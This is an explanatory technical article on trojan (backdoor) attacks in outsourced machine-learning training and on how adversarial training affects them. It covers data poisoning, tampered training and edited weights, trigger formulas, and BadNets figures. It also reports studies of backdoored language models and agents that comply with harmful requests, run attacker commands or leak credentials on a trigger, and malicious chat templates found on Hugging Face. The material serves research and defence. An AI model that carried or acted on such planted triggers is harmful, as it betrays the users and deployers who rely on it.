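# AI trojans in machine-learning-as-a-service: what adversarial training does against backdoors, and the defences built for them

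## Outsourced training and how a trojan enters a model

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model before delivery. The model works normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker wants. A traffic-sign detector might read every stop sign correctly except those with a yellow sticker at the bottom.

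Trojans are a worry because few organisations train a model from scratch. Many use machine-learning-as-a-service (MLaaS), paying an outside provider to train, fine-tune or host a model. Training a large network takes data, hardware, electricity and expertise, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites these demands as the reason for a market in which a small number of institutions train networks for everyone else. A customer can easily measure the average accuracy of the delivered model, but it is much harder to confirm how the model behaves on its worst inputs.

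Engineers often propose adversarial training as a remedy for trojans. It means training a model on the worst perturbation of each example that the trainer can find within a set limit. It is the standard defence against a different attack, in which someone alters an input to fool a model that has no trojan. Adversarial training removes some trojans, leaves others intact and strengthens a few. The result depends largely on the trigger and on how much of the model and its data the customer can still access after delivery.

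### What the customer sends and what comes back

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the transaction in a form that researchers still use. The customer sends the trainer a training dataset and an architecture (the number of layers, the size of each, and the function each neuron applies). The trainer returns a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the customer doesn't fully trust the trainer, it keeps some labelled examples back and accepts the model only if accuracy on them reaches a target. The target might come from a contract, or from a simpler model that the customer trained in-house. A dishonest trainer has to return a model that reaches the target on examples the trainer never sees, and that gives different answers from an honestly trained model whenever the trigger is present.

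Outsourced training takes two forms, depending on whether the customer retrains the model. In fully outsourced training, the customer uses the delivered model as it is. The provider has seen the entire training dataset and decided how to implement the model. In *AI Trojan Attack for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, Pan and Mishra point out that the provider may even hide the model's structure, so that the customer can only send inputs and read outputs. Their customer is also more trusting than the one in *BadNets* and uses the model without further validation. In partially outsourced training, the customer downloads a general-purpose model from a public repository and retrains it on its own data. The attacker never sees that data, has to publish the architecture and weights, and can't predict what the retraining will change. Pan and Mishra, whose experiment concerns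 a model that looks for malicious circuits in chips, consider this setting harder for an attacker.

Whether a customer retrains a model or outsources all the training also affects which defences it can use. A customer who retrains has the weights, some clean data and enough computing power to change the model. One who outsources everything still owns its dataset but may not have the weights.

Commercial services now mix the two settings. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes one where the customer picks an open-weight model (a model whose weights anybody can download) from a list, uploads a dataset and gets finished weights back. If the customer deploys those weights unchanged, the training is fully outsourced, and both the provider and the original model's publisher have had a chance to tamper with the model. Tinker, a similar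 service that The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* covered in 2025, also runs on the provider's clusters. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* leaves the customer in charge of the training loop while the provider manages the machines. OpenAI, by contrast, closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. More of them will probably turn to open weights as a result, and will then have to trust whoever published those weights.

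### Three points of entry

Data poisoning requires the least of an attacker, who only has to slip altered examples into the training set. In dirty-label poisoning, the altered examples have the wrong label. For example, a picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it might be labelled as a speed limit sign. In clean-label poisoning, each altered example keeps its correct label, so a person who checks pictures against labels won't see a mismatch. But the network learns the trigger less strongly, because, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) explains, it can learn the class from its ordinary features and ignore the trigger. The poisoner could be the provider, a contractor who supplies examples, or somebody who edits a web page that a data collector later copies.

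A provider can also tamper with the training process. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a proposal for auditing hosted fine-tuning, says a provider could skip steps, substitute a cheaper base model, change the learning rate, feed in undeclared data, or alter the updates to plant a trojan. The paper does not demonstrate every item on a live run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) adds the case of a single malicious employee who puts poisoned examples into the training set and deletes them once training ends, so anyone who inspects the dataset afterwards finds it clean.

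The last route is to edit the finished model's weights by hand, which requires no training data. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) assumes an attacker who controls the data, the training procedure and the weights, on the grounds that a defence should face a strong opponent. The point of entry matters because some defences examine only the training data and so cannot counter edited weights.

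An attacker often can't add parts to the model. The obvious design for a trojan, a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, would be visible to a customer who had specified the architecture. As Gu and colleagues note, the attacker then has to fit the trigger detector into the weights of the network the customer ordered.

### The trigger and how to measure it

For a patch on an image, the trigger has a short formula:

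x' = (1 - m) * x + m * t

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern and x' is the triggered image. The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original there. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. For example, three neighbouring grey pixels might have brightness 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A mask of 0, 0, 1 and a white pattern leave the first two unchanged and turn the third into 1, which creates a one-pixel trigger. If the last mask value is 0.25 instead of 1, the third pixel becomes 0.75 * 0.2 + 0.25 * 1 = 0.4, a faint spot that a person could easily miss. Some triggers don't fit this formula, such as those in text, where the trigger may be a phrase or a date.

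Researchers describe a trojaned model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, the class the attacker wants. For models that write text, researchers count the triggered prompts that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour.

Some invented figures show why a test on held-out clean data misses the problem. Suppose the customer demands 94% accuracy and tests on 1,000 images. An honest model gets 950 right. The trojaned one gets 948 right and passes. Chance alone moves a score like this by about seven images from one test set to the next, so a gap of two means nothing. On 1,000 images with the trigger, the same model gives the target label 990 times, an ASR of 99%, but the customer has no such images. If q is the share of triggered images in the test, and none of them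 really belongs to the target class, the score comes to at most

(1 - q) * clean accuracy + q * (1 - ASR)

and with q at zero the ASR drops out altogether. Even if five triggered images strayed into the thousand, the model would score about 94.3% and still pass. A larger clean test set only measures the clean accuracy more precisely.

Real figures are similar. Liu and colleagues rebuilt a face-recognition trojan triggered by a particular pair of sunglasses, which had 97.8% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. Their speech-recognition trojan, triggered by a noise pattern, had 99% clean accuracy and a 77% attack success rate.

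Trojans and evasion attacks can both make a model mislabel an altered image, but they happen at different stages. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches at test time for a change to the input that makes it err. Anyone else who studies the same model might find the same weakness. In a trojan attack, the attacker changes the model before delivery so that it responds to a trigger only the attacker knows. The attacker can choose any trigger, such as a plain Post-it note, whereas stickers that fool an untampered stop-sign classifier have to exploit that classifier's quirks. Gu and colleagues described evasion inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected trojans to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because neural networks normally recognise properties of an input and treat them specially.

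### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits and a trigger of one bright pixel in a corner. They tested all 90 ways of making the model misread one digit as another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images that carried it.

The team next trained a standard object detector on 8,612 images of American roads to sort traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. For the trojaned versions, they pasted a trigger about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of the training images and gave the copies false labels. The three triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower.

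| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three trojaned networks have high enough overall accuracy to pass a reasonable acceptance test. But the bomb network was 12 points less accurate than a clean network on ordinary speed-limit signs, so a customer who knew the clean network's accuracy on that class would have had reason to be suspicious. Most customers don't know what accuracy to expect for each class, which is part of the reason they outsource training.

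In another version, the attackers wanted any wrong answer. The trojaned network's accuracy fell from 86.4% on clean images to 1.3% on images with the yellow square. A network trained without the trojan still scored 82.0% on images with the square, so the square alone has little effect. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The trojaned network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

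They then tested partial outsourcing, in which a customer downloads the backdoored American network and retrains its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. On clean Swedish images, the retrained network was slightly more accurate than one built from a clean American network (74.9% against 72.7%). On images with the trigger it was less accurate (61.6% against 70.2%), so the trojan had survived retraining but was much weaker. When the attackers strengthened the trojan in the American network before release, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful customer might have noticed.

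*This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes BadBone, a later attack whose backdoor can go undetected when the customer checks the downloaded model, then become active once the customer adapts it. In one test, the attack success rate before adaptation was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model. On standard image tests, it was close to 99% after adaptation.

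### How little poison it takes

The digit trojan in *BadNets* worked when a tenth of the training images were poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the size of a language model's training set doesn't protect it from poisoning. It had seemed to, because even a small percentage of billions of words is an enormous amount of text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

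Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They repeated the result on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service. In that setting, the provider is honest and the danger comes from whoever supplied the data.

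Producing gibberish is a crude goal for a trojan, and the team did not test whether such a trojan survives the further training that turns a raw model into a product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested survival by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text and keeping all later training clean. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was trained into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary string of the kind a user's own files might contain, the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of triggered prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Counting one success in 32 tries is generous, though a deployed agent does get many tries. The poisoned model scored almost the same as an unpoisoned one on clean benchmarks.

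The publisher of an open-weight model is even better placed to plant a trojan, since it controls everything. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a published agent that leaks the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. The 4-billion-parameter version had 88.0% clean accuracy, against 87.7% for an honestly fine-tuned twin, and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.6%. Across 161 training runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the team's required ASR of 90%, even when those examples made up almost half of the data.

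That floor is not universal. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model write code with a serious security hole, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Careless coding may be easier to teach a model than a new action tied to a date. Poisoning somebody else's data can also be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of the public dataset's roughly 400 million images.

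A customer who adds clean examples to poisoned training data can make a trojan work on more inputs. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data, it classified 60.5% of them as 7. Their explanation is that the patch and the digits 0 to 4 always appear together in the first dataset, so the network can associate the label 7 with the digits. The clean images rule out that association, which leaves the patch as the cue for 7. The trojan already worked on the digits 0 to 4 without the clean data, so in this experiment the added images extended it to other digits rather than creating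 it.

### Laboratory demonstrations and attacks in use

In all of these experiments, researchers attacked their own models. Criminals have so far used shared models in cruder ways. In May 2026, a repository on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, posed as an OpenAI release and drew about 244,000 downloads, though the attackers probably inflated that number. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the password-stealing software was installed by a script that came with the model, not by anything in the model's weights.

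A second case, from November 2026, comes closer to a trojan in the sense used here. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), a report from Hong Kong, describes how the security group Malspark scanned more than 3.27 million repositories on the same site and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,807 times by the time the site removed them. Two carried Windows malware inside the model file. In the other three, the attackers had changed the chat template, the text that formats each conversation for the model. When a user's message contained certain words, the altered template added an instruction for the model to download and run a malicious script. These templates contain a trigger and a hidden behaviour, but both are in readable text outside the weights, so a scanner can find them without running the model, and retraining would not remove them.

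Public cases of a trojan in learned weights causing harm outside a laboratory are much harder to find. Attackers may not bother with such trojans while a malicious script works just as well. Some cases may also have gone unnoticed, since a model like the ones above would have passed its customer's tests.

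## Why adversarial training can leave a trojan in place

Adversarial training trains the model on bad inputs, which an acceptance test leaves out, so it looks like a remedy for trojans. However, it finds those inputs by searching close to the training examples, and it relies on the labels in the dataset. Its effect on a trojan therefore depends on where the trigger lies and how the attacker labelled the poisoned examples.

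### The min-max objective

Most versions of adversarial training use an objective that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for its label. The loss L grows as the model gives y less probability. The change to the input is δ, and S, the perturbation budget, is the set of changes the trainer considers. The inner maximum is an evasion attack, which keeps the weights fixed and finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed inputs.

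Mądry and colleagues set the budget using the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every red, green and blue value in an image change at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the same L2 budget allows a few large changes or many small ones. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, also tried a spatial budget, which limits how far pixels can move, and a perceptual budget, which limits how differently a network's inner layers respond to the original and altered images. A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another. For example, shifting a photograph by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but some pixels along a sharp edge can change from black to white.

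### Projected gradient descent, step by step

No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so trainers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each training example, the trainer does the following:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising each value slightly would raise or lower the loss.
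3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights using the final input and the example's original label.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, with α as the step size:

x_next = project( x_now + α * sign(gradient of L at x_now) )

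On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Suppose one value in a photograph is 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget lets it range from 0.469 to 0.531. If it starts at 0.510 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 0.518, then 0.526, then 0.534, which is outside the range, so the projection returns it to 0.531. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so with seven steps and a weight update, training takes about eight times as many passes as usual.

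To check whether seven steps were enough to find the worst change, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based methods wouldn't find much worse inputs. This evidence is experimental, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

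Adversarial training gives only partial protection even against evasion attacks. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 45.8% of images that a 20-step PGD attack had altered. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, compared with 95.2% for a normally trained network.

### What the training aims for

If adversarial training succeeded completely, the model would give each training example's label to every input within the budget around that example. This condition does not cover inputs further away. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell sharply once perturbations slightly exceeded the training budget. The label also need not be true, because the trainer uses whatever label the dataset contains, including one that an attacker chose.

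### Triggers outside the budget

If a trigger is so faint that the triggered image lies within the perturbation budget around the clean one, a model that is robust around the clean image will give both the same label, and the trojan will fail.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proves a related result for poisoned training data. If an attacker has moved every training input by at most ε without touching its label, then

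average loss on the clean data ≤ average worst-case loss on the poisoned data

where the worst case covers changes up to the same ε. The reason is simple. If the poisoned image is within ε of the original, the original is also within ε of the poisoned image, so the inner maximum already includes it. A trainer who lowers the right-hand side therefore limits the left-hand side too.

The theorem concerns attackers who want the model to do badly on everything, and it bounds the loss on clean inputs, not the attack success rate. Experiments show that adversarial training can work well against this kind of attack. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 6/255 that spoil them as training data. Standard training gave 10.05% accuracy on clean images,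 about the same as guessing, while adversarial training gave 86.89%. However, *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) argues that some poisons of this sort can keep clean accuracy poor even under adversarial training.

A typical trojan trigger doesn't meet the theorem's condition. A yellow Post-it note on a stop sign changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, and a dirty-label attacker also changes the label.

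### A worked example with two triggers

This example uses two invented triggers on an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The first trigger is a 3 by 3 checkerboard of black and white squares on a mid-grey background, which changes 27 values by 0.5 each. The second is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes every value by 0.04.

Assume the model detects a trigger with a linear detector, which adds up the changes in the direction of the trigger and weights every pixel value equally. Assume also that the rest of the picture adds nothing to the sum and that no value is clipped at 0 or 1.

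| | Checkerboard patch | Faint whole-image pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 27 | 3,072 |
| L-infinity size | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| L2 size | 0.5 * √27 = 2.6 | 0.04 * √3,072 = 2.2 |
| Signal in the detector | 27 * 0.5 = 13.5 | 3,072 * 0.04 = 122.9 |
| L-infinity budget | 8/255 = 0.031 | 4/255 = 0.016 |
| Most that the budget can cancel | 0.85 | 48.2 |
| Share of the signal cancelled | 6% | 39% |

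The faint pattern loses a much larger share of its signal, although its budget is half as big. If the changes merely averaged 0.04, the share would be the same, but the L2 size would be larger.

The patch is about 16 times the size of its budget, and the faint pattern is about two and a half times the size of its own. Their L2 sizes are similar, and both are above 2.0, the largest L2 budget that Gao and colleagues tried. Distance alone therefore can't explain why adversarial training works on some triggers and fails on others. An L-infinity budget applies to each value separately, so adversarial training with one weakens a trigger most when the trigger consists of many small changes. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that small L-infinity budgets suppressed a whole-image trigger but not patches.

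By contrast, shifting the checkerboard sideways by one pixel drops the signal from 13.5 to -9, because six of the nine squares the detector checks now have the opposite colour from the one it expects and the other three are background. The same shift would barely change a smooth pattern across the whole image. Gao and colleagues suggest that spatial perturbations easily distort a patch, which would explain why spatial adversarial training worked on patches in their tests. A real network isn't a linear detector and can learn to recognise a patch in several positions, so these figures can't be used to predict attack success rates.

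### Poisoned examples keep their triggers and labels

If the training set contains poisoned examples, the trainer runs PGD on those too. One such example might be a stop sign with a yellow square on it, falsely labelled "speed limit". PGD searches for a small change that makes "speed limit" less likely, and often the best way is to fade the yellow square. The trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model still predicts "speed limit". After many rounds, the model has learned to respond to a faded or noisy trigger as well as to a crisp one. The same process that makes correct predictions more robust has made the trojan more robust.

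By contrast, training on the clean copy of the stop sign requires every input within the budget around it to get the label "stop". The two requirements conflict only if the regions around the two images overlap, which under the L-infinity norm happens only if the trigger changes no value by more than twice the budget. The checkerboard changes values by 0.5, where twice the budget is 0.063, and the faint pattern changes them by 0.04, where twice the budget is 0.031. Neither pair of regions overlaps, so a flexible enough network can meet both requirements and keep the trojan.

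When the regions overlap, some inputs would need two labels, so the worst-case loss can't fall to zero. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, use this conflict to detect poisoning. They prove that in two-class problems, a learner whose set of perturbations includes the trigger can, given enough data, either learn a model that resists the trojan or reject the training set as corrupted. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the worst-case training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples.

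The proof assumes that the learner can find the true minimum of the worst-case loss, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network, and that it is given a set of perturbations containing the trigger. The proof also covers only mislabelled examples. In clean-label poisoning, the clean stop sign and the triggered one are both labelled "stop", so the labels do not conflict and the loss does not reveal the poisoning.

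Manoj and Blum also prove that a trojan needs spare capacity. In their framework, an attack is possible exactly when the learner could choose a model that labels all real data correctly and gives arbitrary labels to some set of triggered inputs. Adversarial training may make such capacity more common, because it needs larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every input. But adversarial training also uses up capacity, because the network has to fit a whole region around each example, and neither paper measures how much is left for a trojan.

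### The trigger as the easiest stable cue

Adversarial training can also strengthen a clean-label trojan, because many of the ordinary features of a class are fragile and the training makes them less useful to the network.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) described such features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Standard datasets contain patterns that predict the class very well, but small perturbations can destroy these patterns and people often can't make sense of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) defines a feature as a function that turns an input into a number. A feature is robust if that number still correlates with the class after the worst allowed perturbation, and non-robust if it correlates only when the input is unperturbed.

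The linear detector shows how this could affect a trigger. Suppose cats differ from dogs by a faint texture of 0.02 per value across the whole image. The texture's signal is 3,072 × 0.02 ≈ 61, more than four times that of the checkerboard, so a normally trained model is likely to use it. A perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 per value, can cancel or even reverse the texture, but it leaves the checkerboard with 94% of its signal. If an attacker has put the checkerboard on some of the cat pictures, it becomes the more reliable sign of a cat during adversarial training.

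Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training made their clean-label trojans more successful on three image datasets. To explain this, they compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a prediction, for a normally trained and an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network relied more on shapes that a person would recognise. They proposed that it also relies more on the trigger, because the trigger is a stable, visible shape that the attacker has paired with the target label.

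The published maps show one clean and one poisoned image, which is weak evidence for a general cause. Another result from Weng and colleagues seems to contradict the explanation, because a trigger they class as non-robust, which removed the blue from a small region, also worked better after adversarial training. But they call it non-robust from a human point of view. Setting a blue value of 0.5 to zero is a change far larger than 8/255, so PGD couldn't undo it. The trigger could well be robust under the formal definition, in which case the result doesn't contradict the explanation.

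Research on accidental cues provides better support. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) finds, in theory and in experiments, that adversarial training makes models rely more on spurious features, such as the background of a photograph. When the researchers strengthened the link between an irrelevant colour or lighting effect and the class, the models became more accurate under attack, as long as the link also held in the test images. Nobody planted those cues as triggers, but adversarial training would push a model to rely on a planted trigger in the same way.

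The explanation fits clean-label poisoning best. In a dirty-label attack, the trigger is usually the only thing in the picture that accounts for the false label, so even standard training teaches the model to use it.

### Trigger strength and the structure of the data

An attacker who poisons training data can choose how prominent to make the trigger in that data, even if the trigger used later on the trained model has to be small, like a sticker on a sign. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) worked out how that choice affects a trojan under standard training.

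Their mathematical model has two classes of data, each a bell-shaped cloud around its own centre. The attacker takes some examples from one class, adds a trigger of strength α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. A simple classifier, such as logistic regression, then trains on the mixture. The number of features is comparable to the number of examples, as in many modern problems. With a squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight that the classifier puts on the trigger direction is approximately

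h(α) = A * α / (B + C * α²)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data and the share of poison. The weight rises, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls. If all three numbers are 1, it is 0.4 at a strength of 0.5, 0.5 at a strength of 1, and 0.3 at a strength of 3. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough. That small weight then responds only weakly to the smaller trigger used at test time.

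Clean accuracy rises with trigger strength because the classifier has to change less to fit the poisoned examples. A strong training trigger is therefore even harder to notice in an acceptance test, though it may work less well. Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise in clean accuracy and the same peak in attack success with ResNet-18, a deep network, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% poison and a 2 by 2 pixel trigger.

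The most effective trigger direction is the one in which the clean data vary least, because the classifier has little natural signal there to offset the trigger. Manoj and Blum similarly show that if the data occupy only a few of a linear model's many dimensions, even a random direction will probably work as a trigger. Both results fit Weng and colleagues' account, in which a trigger has more influence when fewer natural cues compete with it.

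Flynn and colleagues' theory, however, has no inner maximum and covers only mislabelled examples, so it can't predict what adversarial training will do to a trojan. It does suggest a mechanism, though this remains a conjecture. PGD weakens the trigger in the training inputs. If the attacker had made that trigger stronger than the peak, weakening it could push the model to put more weight on the trigger direction, which would make the trojan more effective.

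### Why the search rarely finds an unknown trigger

When customers download a trojaned model and retrain it adversarially on their own clean data, no poisoned examples reinforce the trojan. If PGD happened to produce the trigger, the retraining would teach the model to ignore it. But PGD only tries to make the correct label less likely, so it tends to find whichever wrong answer is nearest.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on trojaned CIFAR-10 classifiers and checked which wrong labels resulted. The trojan's target label was among the least common. For a trojan whose trigger slightly warps the image, the target label made up 1.03% of the errors, compared with about 10% if the errors were spread evenly over the ten classes. The researchers concluded that the trojan's region of input space is far from most clean inputs.

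They then aimed PGD at the target label. Within a budget of 8/255, it reached that label for 97% to 99% of images on three of the four trojans and for 22% on the fourth, whose trigger varies from image to image. A customer wouldn't know which label to aim at, although some trojan defences try each label in turn. Reaching the label also doesn't prove that the search used the trojan. As Abad and colleagues point out, the search can make the model label a cat as a dog by using the ordinary features of dogs.

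Their measurements come from models trained without adversarial training, and the nearest wrong answer can change during retraining. Still, the measurements give a reason to doubt that more steps or more random starts would be enough. Mądry and colleagues ran their 100,000 starts on networks without trojans, and their test couldn't rule out isolated points of high loss. A trojan inside the budget could be such a point.

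Random noise can replace PGD and needs less computation, but it is even less effective against trojans. In the worked example, the worst perturbation within 4/255 cancels 39% of the faint pattern's signal. If each value instead moves up or down by 4/255 at random, most of the changes offset one another, and the signal typically shifts by only 0.7%. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a patch trojan had a 45% attack success rate after training with random spatial changes and 3% after training with adversarial ones, at about the same clean accuracy.

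Even a strong search covers only the kind of change the trainer allows. A customer who expects a patch trigger and trains with spatial perturbations may miss a faint pattern, and vice versa.

### Catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training

Because PGD is expensive, some trainers replace it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_changed = x + ε * sign(gradient of L at x)

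One-step adversarial training can suddenly stop working, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. The model still resists one-step attacks but no longer resists stronger ones. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a one-step method that starts from a random point, using a perturbation budget of 16/255. At its best, the model correctly classified 34.31% of images altered by FGSM, a one-step attack, and 26.01% of those altered by ten-step PGD. By the end of training, the FGSM figure had risen to 76.62% and the PGD figure had fallen to zero.

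Zhao and colleagues explain this as a kind of backdoor. The trainer uses the true label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. If the perturbations for one class share a pattern, the model can predict the class from that pattern instead of from the picture, much as a trojaned model predicts it from a trigger. Mądry and colleagues had already seen networks overfit to FGSM examples, which they attributed to the narrow range of examples the method produces.

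To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged perturbations in the same class from sharing a pattern. The overfitting did not occur, and final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 33.99%. Fine-tuning on clean images, a common trojan defence, also repaired an overfitted model, but the researchers warn that the problem tends to return as adversarial training continues. Training with several PGD steps does not normally fail in this way. They attribute this to its wider variety of perturbations.

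Nobody planted a trigger in the overfitted models. The pattern comes from the training method itself, and it leads the model to the true class, whereas an attacker's trigger leads it to a wrong class the attacker chose. The experiments therefore don't show that a planted trojan survives one-step training or grows stronger. They still matter to customers who pay for adversarial training, because a provider could save money by using one step and deliver a model like this one. A customer who tested it only with FGSM would see 76.62% accuracy on altered images and might accept it.

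## What adversarial training did to trojans in experiments

In 2020, Weng and colleagues reported that adversarial training made trojans in image classifiers much more effective. In 2022, Gao and colleagues reported that it could remove nearly all of them. Both results are credible, and much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in the perturbations, budgets and amounts of poison the two teams used.

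In most of these experiments, the attacker poisons the data and an honest defender trains the model from scratch. A customer who rents computers and trains a model on data from an untrusted source is in the defender's position. A customer who receives a finished model has to retrain it for adversarial training to help.

### Clean-label patches

Weng and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one network normally and the other adversarially. They used the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The trigger was a small patch in the bottom-right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. The poisoning was clean-label, with the patch only on images from the target class. Adversarial training used PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and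 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

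The team deliberately used a weak attack, leaving out the second model that earlier clean-label attacks used to make the trigger easier to learn, so that it wouldn't interfere with the adversarial training. The patch had almost no effect on the normally trained ImageNet network, but the adversarially trained one gave the target label to about two thirds of the images with the patch.

The team poisoned 5% of the training examples, all from one class. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so 5% of the dataset is half of the target class. On ImageNet, the 5% can't be a share of the whole dataset, because a single class holds only about 0.1% of the images. The paper doesn't explain what the 5% refers to in that case.

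Heavy poisoning isn't the whole explanation, however. The team also tried less poison, smaller patches, patches in a randomly chosen corner, and a watermark. In every case the ASR was higher after adversarial training:

| Change to the attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% poison instead of 5% | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
| Smallest patch | 12.2% → 57.0% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
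| Random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |
| Watermark | 17.7% → 84.9% | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |

The smallest patch was a single pixel on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 7 by 7 pixels on ImageNet.

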